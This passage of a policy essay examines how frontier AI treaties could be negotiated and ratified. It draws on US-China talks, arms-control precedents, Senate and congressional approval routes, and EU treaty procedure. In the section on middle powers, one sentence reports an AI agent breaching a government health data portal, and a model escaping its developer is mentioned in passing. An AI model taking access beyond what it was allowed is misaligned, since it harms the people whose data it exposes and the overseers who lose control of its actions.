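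The United States and China gave few details of their AI talks in November. On the 10th, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how their understanding about human control of military AI would work or who would monitor it. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain or when anyone would negotiate them. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue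 next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. UDN reported that the two governments had scheduled the next round for 27 November, but whether it took place is unconfirmed. The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Two-power talks are useful even if they never lead to a treaty. In an article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche warned that if an AI agent from one country got into critical infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how either government would show that it was not attacking on purpose. A call between the two governments could help, and no other state would have to agree to it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the planned US-China channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, according to VOA's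 *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Rivals have also drafted a treaty together and then let others amend it. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Mexico pressed for a duty to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, and the final treaty contains one. But the superpowers mainly wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, whereas a cap on frontier AI would mainly restrain the two powers themselves. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, also thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw room for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspects that the modest September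 results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

This route serves the middle powers poorly because AI incidents will also affect countries other than the United States and China. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, and a direct line between the two powers would not have warned Australia. Countries without a leading developer also use the models and host data centres, and the Netherlands and Taiwan make equipment and chips that the developers can hardly do without. If these countries see the text only when it is finished, they can only accept or reject it, and the two powers will have had little reason to include what they want, such as access to testing. Some of their leverage may shrink before then, since Trump also said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, as KJZZ reported. Even 玉渊谭天, an account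 linked to China's state broadcaster, says in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the talks should let more countries be heard.

The strength of this objection depends on what the two powers are negotiating. An incident channel needs only their consent, and other countries lose little if it comes first. A cap on training would probably need chip-making countries to help enforce it and any country with large data centres to let inspectors in. Those countries would do well to insist on joining the negotiations while the draft can still be changed, as Mexico did.

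### Whether the details must come first

David Manheim, a researcher on AI governance and biosecurity, argues that governments that largely share a clear goal work out a treaty's rules by negotiating, and can update them after signing. He disagrees with people who think talks are premature because nobody knows which chips to track, how to measure dangerous abilities or where to put a threshold. In his view, governments first need a common risk that calls for action and a realistic prospect of verifying and enforcing an agreement. He thinks experts have already said that both conditions are met.

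Manheim blames the weakness of the Pandemic Agreement on the lack of a shared goal. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, others wanted stronger supply chains or more attention to animal health, and the final text included a little of each. By contrast, governments broadly agreed that they had to avoid nuclear war, and they kept negotiating partial treaties to address the problem.

The record partly supports him. When the superpowers submitted identical drafts in 1967, they left the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on it, and they filled it in five months later. The Council of Europe, by contrast, spent over two years on preparatory studies, and its negotiators still diluted the result.

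The best reply is that some details are part of the goal. Two governments can both promise to prevent "unsafe" superintelligence while one means a model that escapes its developer and the other means a model that its rival controls. 玉渊谭天 similarly argues that if the two sides in the US–China dialogue define "major risk" differently, they cannot coordinate on anything that follows. In the pandemic talks, for example, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that governments were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" in September 2026, sixteen months after adopting the agreement.

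Nuclear testing is a harder case for Manheim, because the governments did share a stated goal, a ban on all tests. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958, before the diplomats began negotiating, to study how to detect explosions. The talks later stalled over how many inspections a year each side would accept on its own soil. The Americans lowered their demand to seven, and the Soviets would not go above three. The 1963 treaty therefore did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes, and both countries continued them for more than twenty-five years.

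Still, the two sides learnt how far apart they were on inspections by negotiating, and they agreed on a partial ban. 玉渊谭天 also wants the definition of major risk on the agenda, rather than settled before the governments talk. The case for doing some work beforehand is stronger when the work is domestic. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both governments would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Without domestic reporting, an American official could promise to pass on every warning but might not receive any from the companies.

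## Who must consent before a state ratifies

The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in four steps that took almost six years. The secretary of state signed it in January 1993. In April 1997 the Senate voted 74 to 26 to let President Clinton ratify it, which he did the next day. Congress passed the law requiring American companies to admit the treaty's inspectors in October 1998, about eighteen months after the treaty became binding on the country.

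Only the Senate's vote was consent to ratification. The 1998 act was an implementing law, which gives a government the domestic powers it needs to keep its treaty commitments. *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from ASIL, a society of international lawyers, points out that the Senate does not itself ratify treaties. A president who has the Senate's consent can still decide not to ratify.

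American courts apply some treaty provisions directly. Others bind the United States under international law, but courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law, according to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a report written for members of Congress. A cap on training runs would almost certainly need such a law. Without one, American developers could lawfully ignore the cap even after the Senate had consented to it.

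### Two-thirds of the Senate

The US Constitution lets the president make treaties if two-thirds of the senators present agree, which means 67 if all hundred vote. It also provides for the Senate's "advice". In August 1789 George Washington went to the Senate chamber to consult about treaties with the Southern Indians, and observers reported that he left vowing never to do it again. Presidents soon stopped asking for advice during negotiations, so the Senate usually receives a finished text, as Arvonia's senate did.

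Senators have found a partial substitute in conditions, which a president must accept to ratify. The Senate attached twenty-eight to the Chemical Weapons Convention. One forbids sending samples that inspectors collect in the United States to a foreign laboratory. If the Senate agreed to inspections of AI developers, it might similarly forbid inspectors to take away a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. China would presumably want the same protection, and inspectors would then have to do all their work on site.

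The Senate has also tried getting involved during negotiations. In 1985 it set up a group of senators to observe arms control talks in Geneva. Those talks led to a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the Senate approved by 93 votes to 5 in 1988. The observers' effect on the vote is hard to judge, because conservatives who distrusted arms control still trusted Ronald Reagan.

The nuclear test-ban treaty is the best-known failure. Clinton signed it in September 1996. Republican leaders kept it off the floor for two years, then offered a vote at about two weeks' notice, and the Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests, and that the United States could keep its own warheads reliable without testing. The treaty did not get even a simple majority, so it would have failed without the two-thirds rule that many people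 blame for its defeat. The Chemical Weapons Convention would have passed under either rule. The UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities is a clearer case of the rule deciding the outcome. It won 61 votes to 38 in December 2012 but fell five votes short of two-thirds.

### Majorities in both houses

More than 90% of the international agreements the United States makes never go through this procedure. American lawyers call these executive agreements and reserve the word "treaty" for those approved by a two-thirds vote in the Senate, although lawyers in other countries regard both as treaties if they are binding. Congress is most involved in the kind called congressional-executive agreements, which both houses authorise by passing an ordinary law before or after the talks. The North American Free Trade Agreement is an example.

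Approving an agreement by bill formally takes 51 senators, rather than the 67 needed for a treaty. But opponents can usually block a bill with a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to end, so the difference in the Senate is often only seven votes. Trade agreements under Trade Promotion Authority were an exception, because Congress had promised them a vote. The president must also win over the House of Representatives, which does not vote on treaties.

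Richard Nixon used both routes at once. On 26 May 1972 he and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles and had no end date. Nixon sent it to the Senate, which approved it on 3 August by 88 votes to 2, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. The SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years while the two governments negotiated a permanent agreement. Nixon sent it to both houses for a joint resolution. According to a 1972 Department of State report, the Interim Agreement could take effect only if the ABM Treaty did. The Senate could therefore have stopped both agreements by refusing consent to the treaty.

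Congress used its consent to the Interim Agreement to write part of the mandate for the next round of negotiations. The agreement's freeze allowed the Soviet Union roughly 1,600 land-based missile launchers and the United States 1,054. Senator Henry Jackson proposed an amendment asking that any future treaty not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union. The Senate passed it by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*. Eleven days later the House accepted the Senate's version by 308 to 4, as Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594* records. The resulting law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 92-448* (1972), authorised the president to accept the agreement. Nixon signed it on 30 September and called the agreement the beginning of a process. In 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev settled on equal ceilings.

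The 1972 pair is the strongest precedent for approving a binding arms limit, and perhaps an AI limit, by majorities in both houses. But the Interim Agreement was short-term and so popular that it would very likely have passed as a treaty too. It is therefore weak evidence of whether a president could use a joint resolution to bypass a Senate that had refused, or was about to refuse, the two-thirds vote a treaty needs. Senators bypassed this way would probably retaliate on another issue.

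### The president alone

A sole executive agreement needs no vote in Congress, because the president relies on his own constitutional powers. One example is the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. If the subject clearly belongs to the president, such as the recognition of a foreign government, Congress may be unable to stop him. If it is unclear who has authority, Mulligan notes, a court may consider Congress's attitude, and an agreement that Congress openly opposes is in the weakest position.

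Lawyers disagree about some agreements that fall between these routes. A treaty the Senate has approved may authorise the president to make further agreements under it. Some lawyers also think he needs no specific authorisation if existing law lets him carry out an agreement and Congress has not objected. The Obama administration made a similar argument for the Paris Agreement on climate change. Critics reply that every agreement must rest on the Constitution, a treaty or an act of Congress.

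A president can also make a promise that is not legally binding, as the Trump-Xi understanding on military AI seems to be. Since 2023 the executive has had to report to Congress any non-binding instrument that could significantly affect foreign policy, unless it rests on defence or intelligence authorities. A written version of that understanding might well fall under the exception.

The courts have stayed out of the choice between these routes. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court called the matter a political question and dismissed the case. The State Department considers eight factors when choosing a route, including the risk to the nation as a whole, any effect on the laws of the fifty states, past practice, the agreement's urgency, and whether Congress would have to legislate.

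On those factors, a president acting alone could set up a telephone line for AI incidents, because it costs little, changes no law and would be useful immediately. The same factors favour sending a cap on training runs to the Senate as a treaty, because it would affect a large part of the economy, might override state AI laws, and would need new legislation. Past practice also favours the Senate, since most arms control agreements have gone there as treaties, but it is debatable whether a cap on private firms is arms control.

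### Whether arms-control law would reach private AI

That question has legal consequences in the United States. A statutory provision dating from 1961, available on the government's GovInfo site, forbids any action under an act of Congress that would oblige the country to reduce or limit its "Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner". It allows two exceptions, a treaty and further legislation by Congress. The 1972 joint resolution met the second. The Senate has repeated the principle in declarations attached to several arms control treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its version accepts only a treaty.

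The provision would probably not apply to a cap on private training runs. A model that a company trains to sell to the public is not part of the armed forces, and calling it an armament of the United States would be a stretch. The provision would probably apply if the cap also covered models that the Pentagon trained for itself. It might also apply if the cap were so low that the Pentagon's suppliers could no longer provide what it needed, since the effect on the military would be much the same.

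The provision bears more directly on what Trump and Xi have already discussed. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If a president made that promise binding, a critic could say that he had limited the armed forces in a significant way. The president's lawyers would answer that a rule about who gives an order is not a limit on forces or weapons. They could add that the provision covers only action under "this chapter or any other Act", not what he does on his constitutional authority alone.

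Even where the provision does not apply, the president would need an existing law or a new one from Congress to stop a company from training a model. A president acting alone could therefore promise China a cap that he had no legal power to enforce.

### Washington at the end of 2026

The Trump administration has been inconsistent about what it might agree to, but so far nothing it has announced needs a vote in Congress. In early October, a week after agreeing to the dialogue with China, Trump was rejecting calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He sounded more open to cooperation after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Bessent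 said around the same time that the United States must stay ahead and that its laboratories should continue at the frontier. That position would be compatible with shared testing methods or a duty to report incidents, but very hard to reconcile with a cap on training.

If Trump wanted a treaty, he would need support from the Congress that voters elected on 3 November. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats from January 2027, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). If every senator votes and every Democrat supports him, he would need eleven Republicans for a treaty, or four to overcome a filibuster against a joint resolution. Either looks possible for a Republican president seeking votes from his own party. The new majority cannot start the process itself, because only the president can negotiate a treaty, and he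 can decline to send one to the Senate.

The assumption that every Democrat would support him is optimistic, because some legislators might reject a moderate treaty as too weak. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. Senators who share her views might think a treaty that only required governments to exchange incident reports was just for show.

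Other opponents would object to any binding treaty. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that illiberal governments would not comply with one, and that the United States would lose its lead by complying. They also doubt that anyone could verify compliance, because inspectors would need deep access to models and data, which rivals will not give each other. They worry that limits on what AI systems can do might restrict speech that the First Amendment protects.

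The constitutional concern is the easiest to meet, because the Senate has attached a proviso to earlier treaties that nothing in them requires or authorises action that the Constitution forbids. Verification is harder, and senators who remember 1999 will recognise the problem. But McBride and Thierer's point is stronger for some duties than for others. Inspectors might need the access they describe to check whether a rival has secretly trained a dangerous model, but would need much less to check whether a very large data centre exists. The Senate could reasonably refuse a treaty that requires the first check and consent to one that requires only the second.

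### China and the United Kingdom

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify a treaty. The committee has about 170 members and meets roughly every two months while the full legislature is out of session. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, the foreign ministry or another department prepares a draft for the talks, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approves it. After signature, the State Council sends the treaty to the Standing Committee, which decides by a majority of all its members, and the president of China then ratifies it. The law requires the Standing Committee's decision for political treaties such as those on peace and friendship, treaties on borders or extradition, treaties that conflict with Chinese law, and any treaty that the parties have agreed to ratify. Other agreements may need only the State Council's approval, or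 no approval from above the ministry that signed them.

The Communist Party controls each of these bodies, so the Standing Committee is very unlikely to surprise the government. Chinese ministries and companies may well disagree about an AI treaty, but they will do so before the signature and mostly in private. The leadership can still use the formal step to control when China ratifies. The Standing Committee approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1996, but China did not deposit its ratification until 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States, probably because it was waiting to see what the Senate would do. The two countries also signed the test-ban treaty on the same day, and thirty years later neither has ratified it.

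The British government can ratify a treaty without a vote in Parliament. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, it lays the signed treaty before both houses with an explanatory memorandum. It may ratify once 21 sitting days have passed without either house resolving against ratification. If the House of Commons objects, a minister can explain why the treaty should still be ratified, and another 21 sitting days begin. The Commons can object repeatedly and so block ratification indefinitely. The House of Lords can only force the minister to give reasons. In exceptional cases, the government can skip the procedure and explain why afterwards.

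So far the Commons has not used this power. The government usually has a majority there and largely decides what the house debates, so opponents may find it hard even to get a vote within the 21 days. (In the European Union, by contrast, most important treaties need a vote of the European Parliament.) British legislators have more influence over the implementing law. A treaty does not change British law by itself, so a government that wanted to stop a company from training a model would probably need an act of Parliament, which members can amend line by line. British governments normally get such laws passed before they ratify, and Arvonia would have avoided its breach if its president had done the same.

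### Negotiating at two tables

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A negotiator bargains with foreign governments and also with the people at home whose approval she needs, such as legislators, ministries and interest groups, and terms that suit one group may be unacceptable to the other. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a government's "win-set". Two governments can agree only on terms that fall within both of their win-sets.

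Suppose two states are negotiating a frontier AI treaty whose strictness can range from 0, which requires nothing, to 100, which halts all frontier training. State A has a senate of 100 members, ranked from highest to lowest by the strictest treaty each would vote for. The 51st senator would accept a strictness of up to 60, and the 67th would accept up to 40. State B will not ratify anything below 50, because it thinks a weak treaty would make everyone too complacent to do anything else, which would be worse than having no treaty.

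If State A needs a simple majority, it can accept anything from 0 to 60, and State B can accept anything from 50 up, so a deal is possible between 50 and 60. If State A needs two-thirds, its range ends at 40, ten points below State B's minimum, and no deal is possible, even though the senators' and State B's positions are unchanged. A requirement of 60 votes, as with the filibuster, would put State A's limit somewhere between 40 and 60, and a deal would be possible only if the 60th senator would accept at least 50.

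Concessions can change which limit senators will accept. In 2010 the Obama administration planned to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons, partly to win Republican votes for the New START treaty, which the Senate then approved by 71 to 26. State A's president might similarly offer public money for computing, or get State B to lift a tariff, until the 67th senator was willing to accept 50. Real treaties also have terms besides the limit, such as duration, so a senator who would never accept a permanent limit of 50 might accept it for five years.

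### Whether a difficult legislature helps

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain from having a legislature that would refuse concessions, and Putnam built on the idea. In the example, suppose that the two governments would compromise on 55 under a simple-majority rule. If State A's rules instead required a few more senate votes and its limit fell to 52, State B would have to settle for 52 or less. State A would gain at least three points from the stricter rule, assuming it wanted a milder treaty.

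But if the limit falls further, from 52 to 49, State A gets no treaty, and its negotiator may not know where State B's minimum lies until she has gone past it. State B's parliament can strengthen its own negotiator in the same way, and the two legislatures can together prevent a deal. If State B's parliament demands at least 56, the two states could still agree under State A's simple majority, but not once State A's limit is 52.

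In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 to oppose any climate treaty that limited American emissions without new commitments for developing countries. Every government knew this, so American negotiators could credibly say that the Senate would reject a treaty without such commitments. Yet the Berlin mandate had already ruled them out, and the Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, contained none. President Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate, and the other countries went ahead without the United States.

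The US Senate's reluctance changed the text of the 2015 Paris Agreement. Other governments knew that binding emission targets would not get the necessary 67 Senate votes, so the agreement left each country's target non-binding. On the last day, the American delegation had "shall" changed to "should" in a sentence about rich countries' targets. By then the other governments badly wanted the United States to take part, and no mandate prevented them from giving it the terms it needed.

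The political scientist Peter Evans compared a set of such cases in 1993, in a book he edited with Putnam and Harold Jacobson, and found that leaders seldom chose to limit their own freedom to negotiate and rarely gained much when they did. A hard-to-please legislature helps a negotiator only if the other side believes in it, has room to give way, and would rather have a weaker treaty than none. For frontier AI, other governments would probably make large concessions to bring in the United States, so its negotiators could gain something from the Senate. Those concessions would weaken the treaty, which is a gain only for those who wanted a weaker one. A Chinese envoy could not plausibly warn that the Standing Committee might rebel, but could warn that the leadership would reject the treaty.

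### What a successor can undo

President Obama joined the Paris Agreement in September 2016 without a vote in Congress. Donald Trump took the United States out in November 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump took it out again in January 2026. Presidents could act quickly, but their successors could reverse the decision. If the United States joined and left an AI treaty in this way, a developer planning a data centre for the next ten years would be sensible to wait for the next election before changing its plans, and foreign governments would hesitate to make concessions in return.

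The Senate's consent does less than one might expect to make a commitment last, because the Constitution sets out how the United States makes treaties but not how it leaves them. Congress ended four treaties with France by statute in 1798, and for most of the nineteenth century presidents and legislators shared the decision to leave a treaty. During the twentieth, presidents increasingly acted alone. Members of Congress sued when Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, and the Supreme Court had the case dismissed in 1979 without deciding who was right. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, thirty years after the Senate had approved it by 88 to 2. Thirty-two members of Congress sued, and a court dismissed that case too.

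In 2020 the Justice Department's lawyers declared unconstitutional a law requiring 120 days' notice to Congress before the president left a treaty on observation flights, on the ground that withdrawal is for the president alone. Their opinions bind the executive but not the courts. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) describes a hypothetical in which Congress cuts off the money for announcing an exit from NATO and the president claims exclusive authority to leave anyway. In December 2023 Congress did forbid a president to leave NATO without either the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no president has yet tested the ban.

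A president can end an agreement that he or a predecessor made alone. For an agreement that both houses approved, Congress can write terms for leaving into the law that approves it. If it doesn't, the president may withdraw alone, according to the Justice Department in 2018, although some scholars disagree when the subject is foreign trade, which the Constitution gives to Congress. A joint resolution with exit terms may therefore limit a later president's power to withdraw at least as well as a treaty does.

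Legislative consent still makes a difference in other ways. A president who has persuaded eleven senators from the other party has shown that the commitment has support there, which makes it more awkward for a successor to drop. Leaving a treaty the Senate approved is also harder to reverse. Biden needed thirty days to rejoin the Paris Agreement, but a president who wanted the ABM Treaty back would probably have needed two-thirds of the Senate again. The most durable part may be the implementing law. If Congress had required AI developers to get a licence for large training runs, a president who left the treaty would still have to enforce that requirement until Congress repealed it, though he might not enforce it strictly.

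The drawback of requiring consent is that it can take years. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty ten weeks after Nixon signed it, but took more than four years to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention and three to reject the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI can change a lot in that time. As of December 2026, ChatGPT has been public for only about four years. A dangerous incident could also make a long wait unacceptable.

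Congress can save some of that time by consenting in advance, which the Congressional Research Service (2023) lists among the available methods. In 2018, Congress authorised agreements that let foreign police request data directly from American technology companies. It set conditions that the other country must meet, and gave itself 180 days to object to each agreement. The government signed the first, with Britain, the next year. A similar law could let a president make agreements on incident reports or shared testing within months, and would make it harder for a successor to claim that Congress had never wanted them.

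Advance consent suits duties that legislators can describe before the talks. It is much less promising for a cap on training, because Congress would have to approve either a number that might soon be out of date or a power broad enough to cover any number. The 67th senator, who would not go past 40, is unlikely to give a president such a broad power.

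## How the European Union and other regional bodies divide the work

The European Union (EU) can join a treaty in its own name, and it gives the mandate, negotiation and consent to different institutions. The Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 member governments vote, decides whether to open talks and whether to accept the result. The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiates the treaty. The European Parliament, whose 720 members EU citizens elect directly, can refuse its consent. All three are separate from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that produced the AI convention, although every EU country also belongs to it.

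### Article 218, step by step

Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), one of the EU's founding treaties, sets out how the EU makes international agreements. The Commission recommends a negotiation, and the Council decides whether to authorise it. The Council can give the negotiator directives and name a special committee, usually of officials from the member governments, whom the Commission must consult during the talks. Once the text is finished, the Council decides whether the EU should sign it and whether to apply it provisionally before it enters into force. The EU then needs another Council decision to "conclude" the agreement, its term for agreeing to be bound.

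Before that last decision, the Council must obtain Parliament's consent for several kinds of agreement, including those in fields where the two pass laws together. AI is one of these fields, since they passed the AI Act that way in 2024. On some other subjects, the Council only has to ask for Parliament's opinion. In an emergency, the two can agree on a deadline for consent, which might matter after a serious AI incident. Parliament also has a right to full information at every stage, so its members can object while the wording is still open, which Arvonia's senators could not do.

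The Council normally decides by a qualified majority, which usually requires at least fifteen of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A government can therefore vote against a treaty and still be bound by it. Any member state or institution can ask the EU's Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the founding treaties. If the court finds that it is not, the agreement cannot enter into force unless it is amended or the founding treaties are revised. In December 2014 the court found the EU's plan to join the European Convention on Human Rights incompatible, and negotiators did not agree on a revised draft until 2023.

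Parliament has no vote on agreements that relate exclusively to foreign and security policy. The High Representative, who runs the EU's foreign policy, recommends them, and the Council generally has to be unanimous. Parliament still has a right to be informed. In 2014 the Court annulled the Council's decision on an agreement to hand suspected pirates over to Mauritius because the Council had not informed Parliament promptly, but the judges agreed that Parliament's consent was unnecessary. The EU would probably use the same procedure to join a treaty purely about military AI. In that case, the members of Parliament who called in November for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation might have no vote on it.

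### 1,366 days for the AI convention

The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) reached the Council of the EU on 18 August 2022. The Council authorised the talks on 21 November in *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), which named a working party of telecommunications officials as the special committee. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

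| Step | Completed | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's recommendation | 18 August 2022 | |
| Council's mandate | 21 November 2022 | 95 |
| Adoption of the final text | 17 May 2024 | 543 |
| Signature | 5 September 2024 | 111 |
| Commission's proposal to conclude | 3 June 2025 | 271 |
| Parliament's consent | 11 March 2026 | 281 |
| Council's decision to conclude | 21 April 2026 | 41 |
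| Ratification | 15 May 2026 | 24 |

The total is 1,366 days, or almost three years and nine months. The EU spent 617 of those days between signature and ratification, more than the 543 days between the mandate and the final text.

Opposition doesn't explain the delay very well. Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026) records that the Council asked for that consent on 29 July 2025 and that the two responsible committees approved it six months later by 77 votes to 19. Before that, the Commission had taken nine months to propose concluding a text that was already final.

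Kroet (2026) reported in *Faster trade-deal ratification gets EU member states' support, Šefčovič says* that the EU's trade commissioner wants trade agreements ratified within a year of signature. The EU took twenty months to ratify the AI convention and was still the first signatory to do so.

### Why the EU joined alone

Only the EU may conclude a treaty in a field of exclusive competence. Where competence is shared, the Council can let the EU conclude the treaty alone or insist that the member states join. The member states keep other powers, including those over national security. A treaty that covers one of those powers, or that the Council insists the member states join, becomes a mixed agreement, which the EU and every member state must conclude.

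The EU's exclusive competence over the AI convention comes from its own legislation, the AI Act. Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules or alter their scope. If France and Poland made different promises to other countries about AI systems sold within their borders, the AI Act could no longer apply the same way in both countries.

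The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) compares the convention with the AI Act. Both cover public bodies and private firms, use the same definition of an AI system, and leave out national security, military uses and most research. Under the Court's earlier rulings, a large overlap is enough for the EU to join alone. *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the EU, 2026) agrees that only the EU should become a party. The convention will therefore bind member states such as France and Poland without a vote in their national parliaments.

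In 2022 it was less clear that the EU could join alone, because the first draft of the convention included national security. That October, the Czech officials chairing the Council's discussions offered governments two versions of the mandate in the Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). Option A allowed for the possibility that the convention might cover national security, and so described authority over the subject as divided between the EU and its members. Option B required the Commission to get national security out of the convention and did not mention divided authority. The mandate ministers adopted in November includes Option A's recital on national security and its rule for cooperation wherever authority turned out to be divided.

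The Commission objected to both options because they limited it to matters of exclusive competence. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), it called that limit "legally incorrect". It argued that other countries could raise any subject, so the EU's negotiator needed authority over everything within the EU's powers. It also expected the whole convention to fall within exclusive competence, which proved correct, but only after the negotiators had left out national security.

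The Commission and the Council have argued in court over how tightly the Council can control the Commission's negotiations. *European Commission v Council of the European Union* (2015), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU, concerned a mandate for talks with Australia on linking the EU and Australian carbon markets. The judges let the Council give directives and demand reports, but did not let it have the special committee set detailed positions that would bind the Commission. A government drafting an AI mandate must also decide how tightly to bind its negotiator. Tight instructions protect the government from a negotiator who concedes too much, but also leave the negotiator with little to trade.

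The ministers had a constitutional reason to exclude national security, which another founding treaty makes the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act also excludes it. The ministers even told the Commission not to discuss security uses of AI in the conference of the parties, which will meet regularly to interpret the convention and consider amendments.

If the EU joins alone and each party has one vote in that conference, the EU's 27 countries would together have the same vote as San Marino. The Council of the EU therefore wants 27 votes for the EU, which the Commission would cast as a block. Other parties may find that hard to accept, since the Council of Europe has only 19 members outside the EU and the block could outvote all of them. The parties must adopt the voting rules by consensus, so any of them can object. If the EU does not get the 27 votes, ministers want the Commission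 to propose that member states join alongside the EU. The EU would keep its exclusive competence, but governments might then need approval from their own parliaments after all.

### Two refusals by the European Parliament

The European Parliament cannot amend a treaty, but its refusal can force the negotiators to start again. To trace terrorist money, the United States wanted data from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. The Council approved an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before a new EU treaty gave Parliament a vote on such agreements, according to Greens/EFA, one of Parliament's political groups. The agreement took effect on 1 February 2010. Ten days later, members worried about privacy and reciprocity rejected it by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions, according to Statewatch's *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the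 USA*.

The two sides then negotiated a new version, in which the EU's police agency, Europol, checks each American request. Parliament approved it in July. The veto delayed the agreement by five months but improved it by the members' standards.

The second refusal, of ACTA, was final. The EU had negotiated this agreement against counterfeiting and piracy with the United States, Japan and eight other countries. Critics feared it would lead to surveillance of internet users, and more than two million people signed a petition against it, according to Jasserand (2012), in *European Parliament*. The Commission asked the Court of Justice to examine the text, but Parliament rejected it before the Court answered, on 4 July 2012, by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. After that, no EU country could join on its own either, as Scoop's *European Parliament Rejects ACTA* (2012) explains. Only Japan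 has ratified ACTA, which has never entered into force.

The Commission could renegotiate SWIFT with a single partner, the United States, which badly wanted the data. Renegotiating ACTA would have meant reopening a text that ten other governments had settled, to satisfy critics who mostly wanted no agreement at all. Changing an AI treaty with many parties would likewise mean reopening a text that other governments had settled, so the Commission would be wise to find out what Parliament will accept before the final round of talks. Parliament's right to information gives its members a way to tell the Commission.

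### Wallonia and the risk of a mixed agreement

A mixed agreement gives many more legislatures the power to block it. The usual warning is CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, which negotiators finished in September 2014. The Commission thought the EU could conclude it alone, but most governments and the European Parliament disagreed. In July 2016 the Commission agreed to send it to member states for ratification, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels sends Canada trade deal to EU states for ratification*. *The ratification of CETA in EU member states* (Hurrelmann, 2023) explains that the legal reason for treating CETA as mixed was mostly its rules on investment. But politics clearly mattered too, since the Commission changed its procedure without changing its legal opinion.

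Belgium could not sign CETA without the approval of its regions. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a region of about 3.6 million people, refused, and the EU and Canada missed their planned signing date. Belgian politicians then agreed that Belgium would ask the Court of Justice about CETA's investor tribunals, and Wallonia let the signing go ahead on 30 October. The Court approved the tribunals in 2019.

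Wallonia's parliament did not approve ratification of CETA until June 2026. BRF Nachrichten's *Wallonisches Regionalparlament gibt Ceta grünes Licht* reports that the majority came from two governing parties, the liberals and Les Engagés. Les Engagés had opposed the agreement when the party went by an earlier name, according to The Brussels Times' *CETA debate erupts into a heated dispute in Parliament*.

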